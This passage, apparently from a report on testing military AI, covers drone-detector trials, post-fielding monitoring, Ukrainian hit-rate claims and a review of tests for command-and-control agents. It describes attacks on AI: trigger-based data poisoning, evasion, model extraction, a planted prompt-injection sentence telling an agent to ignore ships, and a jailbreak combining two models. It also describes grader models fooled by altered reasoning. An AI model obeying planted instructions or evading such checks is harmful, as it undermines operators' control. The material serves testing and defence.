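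Even a careful version of this exercise probably overstates how well the operator would perform in service. One event in five was abnormal in the trial, but in service it might be one in a thousand, and people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. A long, dull watch with two or three planted events would be more realistic, though it would yield far less data per hour.

Porter and colleagues also want to know whether troops will have "appropriately calibrated trust" in their systems. In practice, this means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Two crews might respond to the same 100 recommendations as follows:

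| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of 90 correct recommendations | 88 | 76 |
| Accepted, of 10 wrong recommendations | 8 | 2 |

Crew A makes the right decision 90 times and Crew B only 84, so Crew A does better on a simple average. But Crew A acts on four times as many errors. Its habits suit a drone that points a camera, while Crew B's suit one that directs fire. If both crews rated their trust at seven out of ten, a survey would not show this difference.

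Agents trained by reinforcement learning are likely to be the hardest to predict, since they can discover manoeuvres that no person taught them. The December 2024 text of the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, though an update is to follow when test procedures for it mature. Programmes with such agents can still use the manual's questions about users, which do not depend on how a model learned.

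### Deception, poisoning and other attacks

The manual requires tests of survivability and lethality to include attacks on the AI itself. It lists data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction, and testers must also consider weaknesses in the data, the model and the sensors. It does not specify particular attacks within these categories, which is sensible because a fixed set would soon be out of date and developers would know what to prepare for.

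Field trials are well suited to testing evasion, which means deceiving a system in use so that it gives a wrong answer. The opposing side can hide, disguise its vehicles or set out decoys, and testers can see whether the platoon still finds the opposing troops and vehicles. It matters who plays the opponent, because engineers tend to think of changing the image, while soldiers think of approaching from behind.

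Data poisoning means tampering with the data used in training, validation or testing. A field trial is a weak way to find it, because a poisoned model may work perfectly until it encounters the attacker's trigger. If the trigger is a marking that appears on one vehicle in 500, a trial with 100 vehicles has only about an 18 per cent chance of including a marked vehicle. Testers need to check where the data came from and who could have changed them, and to examine the model before the trial.

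Interrogation means querying a system to learn about it. The manual's glossary loosely defines extraction as using AI techniques to retrieve specific information or features from data. Security researchers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean copying a model or recovering its training data through repeated queries. Both attacks are well suited to laboratory testing, where an outside team can work on a unit as if the enemy had captured it. A programme should specify which kind of extraction it is testing for, or two contractors could meet the same requirement with unrelated tests.

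Passing a test against known attacks gives limited assurance, since an opponent will look for new ones. Porter and colleagues propose measuring how quickly opponents develop exploits and how quickly developers counter them. If an opposing team needs 10 days to find a new weakness after each repair, and developers need 30 days to repair it, the system is open to attack for 30 days in every 40. Cutting the repair time to 5 days reduces this to 5 days in every 15. Testers can measure both times if the trial lasts long enough for several rounds.

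### The Marines and the robot

The best-known free contest between troops and a detection system comes from DARPA's Squad X programme, which was developing ways to sense people approaching a squad. Phil Root, deputy director of one of the agency's offices, described it to Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot to provide training data. On the seventh day they played against it, and any Marine who touched the robot without being detected would win.

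All eight participants evaded detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. The software had learned to recognise people by how they look when walking, so it missed people who were tumbling or hidden.

The contest revealed the weakness because it gave the opponents a clear goal and let them choose how to reach it. Held-back images from the first six days would not have revealed it, because they would have shown more Marines walking. A scripted test might not have revealed it either, because few planners would have included somersaults.

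It is much weaker as a measurement. If the eight attempts were independent, eight successes would put the Marines' true success rate above about 69 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But two Marines shared a box and two used the same acrobatics, so there were fewer than eight separate tests. Root's account also lacks a comparison group. Eight more Marines could have approached at a normal walk, with all sixteen assigned at random to walk or improvise. If the robot had caught all eight walkers and none of the others, luck would have been a very poor explanation, because that split would happen by chance only once in 12,870 trials.

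The Marines had also spent nearly a week with the robot, which is longer than most enemies would get, although an enemy who captured one could have more time. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. The more lasting lesson he drew was that opponents will always be able to change their behaviour. A newer detector trained on boxes and fir trees would need to be tested again, preferably against different Marines.

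### What live trials leave out

The design above gave 16 or 32 runs, enough to find large effects but far too few to show that a failure is rare. Live trials also differ from war in ways that more runs would not fix.

Some of the differences exist to protect people. If boats must stay 200 metres apart, testers never observe how the software behaves at 50 metres, where collisions happen. They can restore some realism by using an inflatable target or an empty old hull. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon broaden its safety policies for tests, because uncrewed systems pose a different risk to life from crewed ones. That would allow harder tests of boats far from people. But people still tow, launch and repair uncrewed systems, and the capsized support boat shows that they can be at risk.

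Field trials are also limited in scale. DOT&E reported that the F-35's testers needed a simulator partly to test the jet against dense threats. A swarm of a thousand enemy drones would present the same difficulty, since someone would have to buy and fly them.

Opponents in a trial usually follow a script, and the factorial design depends on it. They have to use nets and decoys in roughly the same way in all eight runs that call for them, or the comparison with the other eight means little. Free play gives up that control. The opponents learn from each round, so their tenth attack differs from their first, and averaging the ten would hide the trend. Free play is still useful for seeing how opponents adapt, and a programme can add several days of it after the 16 scripted runs. It should report the free play separately and in order, including how long the opponents took to find their first successful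 trick.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from field trials. The public knows of the boat collision because Reuters obtained videos and found people willing to talk. Militaries have good reason to conceal which disguise defeats a detector, but less reason to conceal how many runs took place, under what conditions, and whether the system met its requirement. Outsiders need that information to tell a thorough trial from a demonstration.

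### Is live testing too slow?

Many officials believe that adversaries are moving too fast for long trials. T.X. Hammes of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that decisions in the Navy's system had usually taken years and now had to be made fast. This is a strong objection to holding one large trial at the end of development, but a weaker one to trials themselves, since the half design takes eight days at two runs a day.

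Skipping the trial leaves the faults in place, and their cost tends to grow with every unit built. BlackSea was producing dozens of boats a month when Reuters reported the collision, and the Navy had committed at least 160 million dollars to the firm. At 24 boats a month, finding a fault three months late adds 72 boats to the repair list. If each repair cost 20,000 dollars, the delay would add 1.44 million dollars. Fixing a fault with a software update would cost much less, while fixing one in the hull or the sensor mounting could cost far more.

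The F-35's late simulated trials show the same problem on a larger scale. Both cases support holding small trials before production speeds up. If the soldiers in the earlier example distrust the drone's alerts, changing the display on two prototypes is a small job, but changing it on a thousand drones also means retraining everyone who learned the old one. The two cases do not establish a general ratio between the cost of early and late discovery, and advocates of testing who quote one should give its source.

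The Navy's drone-boat trials off California embarrassed the service, damaged equipment and put a man in the water, but they exposed faults in testing rather than in a war. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach" between operators and industry. That is a fair defence if the next trial repeats the conditions of the accidents, with a stalled boat in the path and another under tow.

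Some systems need more than a short trial. Porter and colleagues discuss systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly, and compare them to medical residents, who begin with low-risk work under supervision. The military would first field a system's least risky capability. While troops used it, the system would record what it would have done with its riskier capabilities. For example, a drone might spend a year finding vehicles while recording when it would have fired. Testers would widen the system's permissions and relax supervision as it proved competent.

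Testers could compare those notes with what the vehicles turned out to be, to estimate how often the drone would have chosen the wrong target. They would learn less about what happens after the first shot, because the vehicles in the recording do not react to it, whereas vehicles under fire would scatter, hide or shoot back.

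## Monitoring after fielding and in war

A drone that spends a year recording when it would have fired is still being tested, even though troops already depend on it. Every fielded model needs a similar record, because conditions keep changing after the trial that produced its test score.

### Why a test result expires

The American firm Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had places like Iraq and Afghanistan in mind and expected little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies. In Ukraine, from 2022, Russian jammers broke its links and shortened its range, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

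A learned detector can go out of date in several ways. Snow or a replacement camera changes the pictures it receives. Targets can also become rarer while the pictures look the same, which lowers precision but leaves recall unchanged. Sometimes the correct label changes. Once an army starts driving captured enemy trucks, a picture that used to mean "enemy" may show a friend.

Most current models do not learn by themselves in the field, as the National Academies committee noted, so their parameters change only when engineers retrain them. However, an agent that keeps a memory of earlier tasks can change its behaviour without retraining. DoD's manual warns testers that two training runs on the same data may produce different models. A test score from before retraining therefore does not apply to the retrained model, even if the engineers added only a few images.

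An opponent can also shorten a model's useful life by capturing it. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer with unencrypted object-recognition software in a drone's wreckage. Anyone who can run such software on a bench can test camouflage patterns until one prevents detection, without flying a drone. Encryption makes this harder, and CSIS describes it as a way for Ukrainian makers to protect their lead.

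### The monitoring cycle

DoD's manual requires each programme's test strategy to include a plan for monitoring the system, and the programme manager must set the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. The manual gives no figure for how large a change must be to trigger them, so a programme could meet the requirement by setting very lax criteria.

Monitoring starts with a log like the one field trials need, but each entry should also give the model version, which people tend to forget. If a unit's drones carry three versions and the log entries omit the version, nobody can tell whether a rise in errors was caused by enemy action or by a model update.

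Software can look for drift in the inputs without knowing any correct answers. It might compare this week's brightness, alarm rate and average confidence with those in the original test. This is quick and cheap, but it can only warn of a possible problem, not measure the error rate, because a large change in the pictures may not make the system less accurate. Frequent checks also produce false warnings. If a daily check has a 5 per cent chance of a false warning and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is about 79 per cent.

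To learn whether accuracy has fallen, someone has to confirm what the objects were, using a patrol, another sensor or later imagery. The confirmed examples can also serve as new training data. The National Academies committee cautioned that more field data can make a model significantly worse if the data are corrupt or an enemy has poisoned them. An enemy who knows that a drone's pictures are used for training has a reason to park decoys where the drone will photograph them, so people should check the labels before retraining.

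After retraining, engineers have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones, a practice called regression testing. Here is an invented case in which they added pictures of tanks under metal screens:

| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Screened tanks found | 55% | 82% |
| Uncovered tanks found | 93% | 91% |
| Civilian buses mistaken for military trucks | 1% | 4% |

A test with only screened tanks would approve the new model. A commander who operates near a bus route would probably reject it.

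A unit needs to be able to recover from a bad update. According to the manual, test organisations should support automatic alerts, systems that disengage the model, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The earlier version still has the weakness that prompted the update, so the safer mode may be the better choice. For a drone that picks its own targets, the safer mode could require an operator to confirm each one.

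### Commercial telemetry and jammed links

A commercial firm gets through this cycle quickly because its software sends back data over a steady connection and its customers supply many of the correct answers. When a customer corrects a misheard word in a transcript, the firm learns that the model was wrong and what it should have written. Feedback is harder to get for some firms, such as a bank that blocks a payment without knowing whether it was fraudulent. The bank can still ask the customer, whereas a drone unit cannot verify a suspected enemy truck by contacting its crew.

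Military links also limit what a unit can send. Half an hour of compressed video at 5 megabits a second comes to 9 gigabits, which would take 25 hours over a jammed link that carries 100 kilobits a second. A 50-kilobyte still of one detection would take four seconds. However, a log of detections contains no missed targets, so analysts can use it to check precision but not recall. The drone should therefore also save some frames at random.

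Single-use attack drones are even harder to monitor. The explosion destroys the recorder, and a drone that loses its link rarely comes back. Analysts have only the video that reached the pilot, and perhaps footage from a second drone overhead.

The National Academies committee wanted fielded systems to carry instruments that warn users of a possible attack or an unexpected drop in performance. These instruments can work on board with no communications link, but without confirmed outcomes they can only detect that something looks unusual.

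### How many outcomes reveal a fall in accuracy

Suppose a model was right 90 per cent of the time in its tests, and a unit wants to know if its accuracy has dropped to 80. The unit accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. This is the power analysis that testers use to check a simulator, but one-sided, because the unit cares only about a fall. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed outcomes is

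n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of catching the drop. The unit would sound the alarm if 12 or more of the 69 answers were wrong. An exact calculation for that rule gives a 4 per cent risk and a 75 per cent chance.

A commercial service with a million requests a day, whose users confirm or correct 1 per cent of the answers, collects 69 outcomes in about ten minutes. A small military unit that confirms two outcomes a week needs eight months. If the unit stops at 20 outcomes and keeps the false-alarm risk below 5 per cent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of detecting the drop.

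A running score, which statisticians call a cumulative sum or CUSUM, can save some time. The unit adds 6 points for each wrong answer and subtracts 1 for each right one, never lets the total go below zero, and sounds the alarm at 26. Five errors in a row are enough to trigger it. If accuracy has dropped to 80 per cent, the alarm comes after about 51 outcomes on average. If accuracy is still 90 per cent, a false alarm comes after about 560 on average. The method is faster partly because it produces more false alarms, with roughly a one in ten chance of one over 69 outcomes.

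Pooling results across units helps more. Ten units that each confirm two outcomes a week reach 69 confirmed outcomes in under a month, provided they use the same version of the model in similar conditions. If engineers update the model every two weeks, though, a single unit confirms only about four outcomes per version, which is too few to judge any version.

### Claimed hit rates in Ukraine

Much of the public evidence on learned guidance in war comes from Ukraine and concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot flies using video goggles. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and machine-vision software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Under the Pentagon's directive, such a drone would be semi-autonomous because a person selects the target. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called the present stage "task-level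 autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

In March 2025, CSIS put the success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, but doesn't give the number of flights behind these rates. It also describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which is consistent with a starting rate of 20 per cent but not 10. Highly skilled pilots typically reached 30 to 50 per cent under manual control. If units gave the new modules to their best crews first, the crews' skill explains some of the improvement.

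In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes AI modules for FPV drones, claimed a rise from 20 to 80 per cent, citing preliminary results from one brigade that used his products. CSIS had also interviewed him, so the two sets of figures may not be independent. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the newspaper she suspected that marketing drives much of the talk of AI in Ukrainian drones.

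Outside accounts are less flattering. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes combat footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment. Breaking Defense reported in early 2024 that neither side's AI drones had made a measurable impact in more than four months at the front, and that the Russians may have switched off the Lancet's AI guidance. The Kyiv Independent described a demonstration in western Ukraine where light rain blurred a drone's camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes before it recovered and found its practice target.

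Manufacturers also disagree with one another. One who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years told Ukrainian media in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble following moving ones. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat. Different cameras may explain the gap, but a manufacturer who admits faults in his own technology is more credible on this point than one who is selling it.

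These accounts are already old by the standards of the war. The Institute for the Study of War found no use at scale on either side as of early June 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range "middle strike" drones. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports that analysts counted 130 strikes by intermediate-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. That count is good evidence of activity but not of accuracy, because it doesn't include how many drones Ukraine launched. The hit rate would be 65 per cent if it launched 200 and 10 per cent if it launched 1,300.

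Hit rates also depend on which stage of the flight they cover. Ukrainian officers told the Royal United Services Institute that about 10 per cent of long-range drones get through to well-defended targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. If guidance then succeeded in 80 per cent of those cases, only 8 launches in 100 would end in a hit. Both the 80 per cent and 8 per cent rates could be accurate, but a manufacturer would advertise the higher one.

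### Camouflage, decoys and the speed of updates

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use inflatable tanks, dummy artillery and camouflage. In 2024, Russian crews began building metal shells over some tanks to protect them from drones, which changed the tanks' outlines. CSIS credits AI software with countering decoys and camouflage, but elsewhere lists both among the most pressing challenges for target recognition. The Institute for the Study of War reviewed Lancet footage that showed hits on some artillery and rocket launchers but no attacks on camouflaged targets.

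Updates can also fix weaknesses unrelated to the enemy. A simple tracker follows a patch of pixels, so it can lose a truck that drives into shadow. According to Azhnyuk, his company's newer networks recognise the truck itself and keep tracking it through shadows and tree lines. More footage helps train such networks. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites a BBC account in which a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes said that Ukraine's Hornet drones had trained on thousands of hours of film of Russian equipment.

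How often the models change is harder to establish. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers retrain them frequently and prefer small models, which they can update quickly, but it gives no specific interval. It also reports that military authorities let companies train on selected data inside a protected environment. Adapting one kit's hardware to a new type of drone took from several weeks to a month, so software may change faster than the aircraft that carries it. Molloy's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, also describes accelerating cycles of adaptation. None of this shows how thoroughly anyone retests the updates.

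### Why combat is realistic but weak evidence

Combat exposes a system to conditions that field trials leave out, including real jamming, frightened crews and an unscripted enemy. But it is a poor experiment, because commanders choose the targets, the crews and the weather to fly in, and nobody flies the same mission without the software for comparison.

The best public illustration comes from drones without AI guidance. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports statistics he kept on his team's missions over six months. In 43 per cent of sorties, the drone hit the right target and exploded. In about another 10 per cent, it hit but the warhead failed, so a maker of guidance software could fairly report a hit rate of about 53 per cent. If the total includes missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming, the success rate falls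 to between 20 and 30 per cent. Most of the targets had already been hit by another weapon, so even a successful strike often added little.

Jajcay's log also helps in judging the claims for AI guidance. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of his team's sorties. If software had turned all of those into hits, the hit rate would have risen to 74 per cent, within the range that CSIS reports. A team like his could therefore reach that range, but only if guidance saved nearly every jammed drone or also prevented many pilot errors.

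Even when crews report honestly, the recorded success rate can be too high if they confirm hits more often than misses. Suppose 100 drones fly and 50 hit. Crews confirm 90 per cent of the hits, because the explosion is visible from another drone, but only 30 per cent of the misses, because many of those end with a blank screen. The records then show 45 hits and 15 misses, a success rate of 75 per cent instead of the true 50. A strike on the wrong person may also be logged as a hit. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could distinguish a tank from a human but not a soldier from a civilian. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians, a danger that a hit rate would not reveal.

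Some Ukrainian units charge Western firms to operate their drones in battle and give them the data, according to *Drone Wars*, which cites Bondar and appeared in The Reset, a British politician's newsletter. The data may be excellent, and firms need them. But the payments are another reason for caution, because the unit wants repeat customers and the firm wants a figure it can use to sell its drone. An outsider should therefore ask for the full list of launches.

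A brigade could get much better evidence with little extra effort. While guidance modules are scarce, some drones have to fly without them anyway, so crews could draw lots to decide which missions get one and record every request, launch and outcome. If the true success rates were 20 per cent without the module and 80 per cent with it, a dozen flights in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Because an effect that large is easy to verify, a brigade has good reason not to rely on the manufacturer's word for it.

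### Qualified testers in front-line units

In 2025, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, proposed moving some testing into the units themselves. He expected AI updates to arrive in "hours and days, not months and years" and doubted that each could go back to a central test facility during a war. He argued that a model without regular updates would become outdated, and that an adversary could make it worse than having no AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he imagined each unit having a qualified tester who wore a special patch, like a Top Gun graduate. He offered this as an idea to think through, not as a finished plan.

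In 2023, the National Academies committee had similarly advised the Air Force to consider training some of its testers to work inside operational units. It also said that existing emergency procedures, such as the one for reprogramming electronic-warfare equipment, could serve as models for urgent AI updates.

A tester in the unit would see new camouflage on the day it appeared. They could run automated regression tests on a laptop, test the update in flight against a captured vehicle, load it on a tenth of the drones and keep the old version ready. But they would have few confirmed outcomes to judge it by, and they would be working under a commander who wants the update that night, perhaps with the manufacturer's engineer beside them. An update that works in their sector may also fail in the next one.

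Central testers can pool results from many units and search for rare faults. They can also keep the independent test set secret, which would be hard if every front-line unit had a copy that the enemy might capture. Shanahan did not propose to abolish central testers. He called the American services the best in the world at testing and warned that fielding AI as fast as possible to compete with China would be risky.

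Unit and central testers could divide the work by how much harm a bad update can do. A unit's tester might approve a better tracker for three days, for that unit only, while a central server scores it on the secret images and returns a pass or fail for each type of target. Central testers would need to refresh those images often, because when updates are frequent, a bad one will eventually pass by luck. An update that adds a new class of target, or lets the drone strike without an operator's confirmation, should wait for the central result.

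## Reviews of test methods for language models and agents

Unit and central testers both need to know when a model has changed. They know when a drone's detector has changed because engineers have to retrain it. The Pentagon is now also buying agents, whose behaviour can change between updates. An agent is a large language model and software that runs it in a loop. The model is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can summarise a report or write a database query. The software runs the query, stores the result in memory and feeds it back to the model, which produces the next step.

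### A gap in the Pentagon's manual

DoD Manual 5000.101 does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The operational test office planned to extend the manual to both, but public records don't show whether it has. DAU's log of policy changes lists no revision up to April 2026, but it also omits the manual's original publication, so it could omit a revision too.

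The exclusion does not exempt language models from operational testing. The parent instruction, 5000.98, covers every system the Pentagon obtains through its Defense Acquisition System, according to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. A programme manager therefore has to test a language model without an AI-specific procedure. Some methods in the manual would still help, such as fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program many slightly altered inputs. Its measures of accuracy, precision and recall are less useful because they need a correct answer for each case, and there may be several correct plans for moving fuel.

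### From one label to a chain of actions

An image classifier receives a picture and produces a label. An agent looking for reinforcements for a sector might search a readiness database, read a maintenance report, get a route from a second agent and write a recommendation. If it can use any of five tools at each of ten steps, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, possible tool sequences. The final recommendation can also be right by luck, for example if the agent relied on an old report that happened to still be accurate.

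Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how well existing test methods suit AI agents used in command and control, the work by which commanders direct their forces. The AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme at Arcadia Impact, published the review in August. It describes evaluating the most advanced models as an open problem even for their developers, and notes that two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026.

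The team screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices from them. A practice counted if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. The team also held a dozen interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with people who work in operational testing, procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy. From the descriptions of the practices it derived eight assumptions that testers make about a system, in four groups:

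| Group | What established tests assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe in advance (1) the system's possible behaviour, (2) its inputs and (3) the tools and systems it connects to |
| Stability | (4) Repeated trials are comparable, (5) results stay valid until someone changes the system, and (6) its objective stays fixed |
| Composability | (7) Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole |
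| Supervisability | (8) A person understands the system well enough, and has the time and authority, to stop it |

### Describing an agent in advance

Testers usually sort a system's behaviour into classes and try an example from each. This can go wrong, as in one of the review's scenarios, where an agent recommends where to send units. The agent might recommend moving a maintenance unit between support areas, or moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both recommendations reassign a single unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the harmless one. Sorting them by their consequences would help only with consequences the tester had thought of.

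An agent also selects some of its own inputs. In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and chooses which radars, aircraft and allied reports to consult. Suppose the picture is 90 per cent accurate in normal conditions and 75 per cent accurate under jamming. If the agent switched from radar to allied reports when the jamming began, the drop in accuracy could come from the jamming or from the change of source. Testers can separate the two effects with extra runs that keep the sources fixed.

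The text an agent retrieves can contain instructions as well as information. An enemy could plant a sentence in a public report telling any software that reads it to ignore a group of ships, and the language model may treat it as a command. Checking the report's format would not catch this.

The approved list of connected systems can also go out of date without anyone altering the agent. For example, when another country joins a coalition network, it brings its own agent, secrecy rules and rules of engagement.

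### Memory and changing behaviour

The same agent can give different answers to the same problem. If it proposes plan A in 70 per cent of runs and plan B in 30 per cent, two headquarters that use it separately will get different plans 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Even if both plans are sound, the two headquarters could work against each other. Judging one plan at a time would not reveal this, so testers need to repeat the same problem many times and measure how much the plans vary.

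Memory also changes an agent's behavior, but more slowly. Suppose the naval agent infers on Monday that a slow contact is a fishing boat, and stores that inference alongside the radar data. The officer who takes over the watch on Tuesday receives both and may not be able to tell the inference from the data. The agent's later answers depend on the inference, although its software version has not changed. Existing rules mostly require new tests after a declared change, so this change would probably not trigger a retest. Erasing the memory after every watch would make the agent more stable, but continuity between watches is one of the reasons for using it.

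The third problem is detecting when an agent has drifted from its task. An agent that coordinates several levels of command may reorder its priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the new list can look the same in both cases. A tester can tell the two apart by controlling the intelligence the agent receives. If the priorities change when the situation has not, the agent has probably drifted.

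### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, a mission takes 50 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. If errors are independent, the chance of completing the mission is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

or 61 per cent. Real agents can sometimes recover from an error, and their errors are often linked. The figures below show how much these assumptions matter. All of them start from 99 per cent success per step.

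| Assumption | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no recovery | 61% |
| A checker repairs 80% of errors | 90% |
| The checker repairs 80% of errors but spoils 0.5% of correct steps | 71% |
| The checker relies on the same faulty data and repairs only 20% of errors | 67% |
| Most errors fall in one mission out of ten | 86% |
| Success per step falls to 97% after step 25 | 36% |

A checker that repairs 80 per cent of errors cuts the failure rate per step from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which gives an agent about a 90 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without a failure (0.998⁵⁰). Most of that gain disappears if the checker uses the same wrong map as the agent, because it will then approve the agent's mistakes.

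Linked errors can also raise the completion rate. The 86 per cent figure assumes that the agent succeeds at 99.9 per cent of steps in nine missions out of ten and 90.9 per cent in the hard tenth, an average of 99 per cent. But it completes fewer than one in a hundred of the hard missions. If those are the missions against a capable enemy, the 86 per cent overall rate would not reassure a commander.

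The last row represents an agent that becomes less dependable as its history grows. A planner relying on tests that stopped at step 25 would have expected 61 per cent. Richard and colleagues cite several evaluations of long tasks in which small mistakes accumulated and led to failure, so at least some test runs need to be as long as a real mission.

### Several agents and one supervisor

Composability becomes a problem when one agent divides a job among others. In the review's planning scenario, separate agents work on supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. The supply plan might assume that a brigade moves on Tuesday, while the strike plan assumes Monday. Each plan could pass its own test, since the conflict appears only when someone combines the plans. Human staffs might have noticed the conflict when they talked to each other, but the software has replaced those conversations.

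In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which the review cites, an attacker who used two models together obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. The result shows that testing each model separately can miss a large risk. The 43 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often a planning system would fail, because the attacker combined the models on purpose.

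Testing the whole assembly is necessary but can still be inconclusive. According to another study cited in the review, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs, so a tester who ran each design only once could easily pick the wrong one.

How well an officer can supervise an agent depends partly on how many recommendations the officer must review. An officer who receives 60 an hour has a minute for each, and one who receives 240 has 15 seconds. If the officer approves 99 per cent of them, the agent may be very reliable or the officer may have stopped checking them. The review recommends recording rejections and the reasons for them. Testers could also plant recommendations they know to be wrong, as in the drone exercise described earlier, because a record of rejections does not include the bad recommendations that the officer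 accepted.

### Claims that tests might still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims covering specifiability, stability and composability. They leave out supervisability, apart from how people give the system instructions, because testing it requires research on human operators and a stable measure of the agent's performance. This omission is serious because many official assurances about military AI depend on human control.

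The most practical of the ten claims limits the agent to a stated role. Testers might approve it only to propose supply routes for one division, using six named databases. Driverless-car developers similarly specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive. An enemy makes a military role harder to describe, but even a rough limit gives testers a definite set of conditions to sample.

A second claim is that testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable. They record every tool the agent uses and check which tools it chose, the order it used them in and the details of each request. Reading thousands of these records is slow, so some researchers use a second language model to grade them. The review advises against relying on this for certification, because rewording the grading instructions can change the verdict even when the meaning stays the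 same. In one study, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the false positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

Engineers can also use separate software to enforce rules on how the agent uses its tools. For example, the software could block any order to move a screening unit within two hours of an attack unless an officer has approved it. This is probably the strongest of the proposals, because testers can check the rule without predicting everything the model might write. But many military goals, such as keeping a plan faithful to the commander's intent, are too vague to turn into a simple rule.

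To test stability, testers would first run the same task repeatedly with the same model, tools and starting memory to learn how much the results normally vary. They could then look for larger changes in service. To find out whether memory caused a change, they can alter one stored item at a time and compare the results with those of an agent that has no memory. They can also keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested and give it a sample of the live inputs. If the fielded agent's answers move steadily away from the copy's, its accumulated memory is a likely cause. The copy's answers aren't necessarily the correct ones, though, since the fielded agent may have learned something true.

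If a fielded agent has stored something false, someone has to correct every copy. Deleting a mistaken entry about a fishing boat from the main memory does not remove it from a summary that another agent has copied. A test could plant a false report, withdraw it, and measure how long the last copy remains. A correction that takes an hour may be fast enough for planning a campaign but far too slow for air defence.

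To test a group of agents, testers can insert known errors into the messages the agents exchange and trace how far each error spreads. The review also supports reopening the group's approval whenever someone adds or replaces an agent, because testing the new agent alone does not establish how it will affect the others. When tests cannot settle a question, the review recommends giving the evidence an expiry date and making a named party responsible for the remaining risk.

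### How much weight the review can bear

The review is good evidence of what official test documents contain, but much weaker evidence of how testers work because, as the authors acknowledge, agencies may have better methods that are informal or classified. The 240 practices are not a count of tests carried out, and the review does not report whether two people reading the same document would extract the same practices.

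The interviews add little independent support. The team chose interviewees through personal relationships, and people in the same professional circle often share a view of the problem. The interviewees spoke without attribution, so readers cannot tell how many disagreed. However, the main findings are based on the documents and would hold without the interviews.

A more basic limitation is that the team did not test any agents. For each assumption, they recorded how some property of agents violates it. This procedure was likely to find violations, so the conclusion that agents weaken all eight assumptions is less surprising than it sounds. It also does not show how large the resulting errors are. Some of the assumptions already fail for simpler systems, as the Air Force targeting experiment showed. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and researchers have not tried them in command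 and control.

A programme could test the review's central claim. Testers would write down their predictions of an agent's error rate, give the agent a month of low-risk work and compare the predicted rate with the actual one. If the predictions proved accurate for several different agents, the claim would look exaggerated. Until someone does this, the review's reasoning is plausible enough to justify caution about old test results, especially for agents that keep a memory.

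### The request for an evaluation harness

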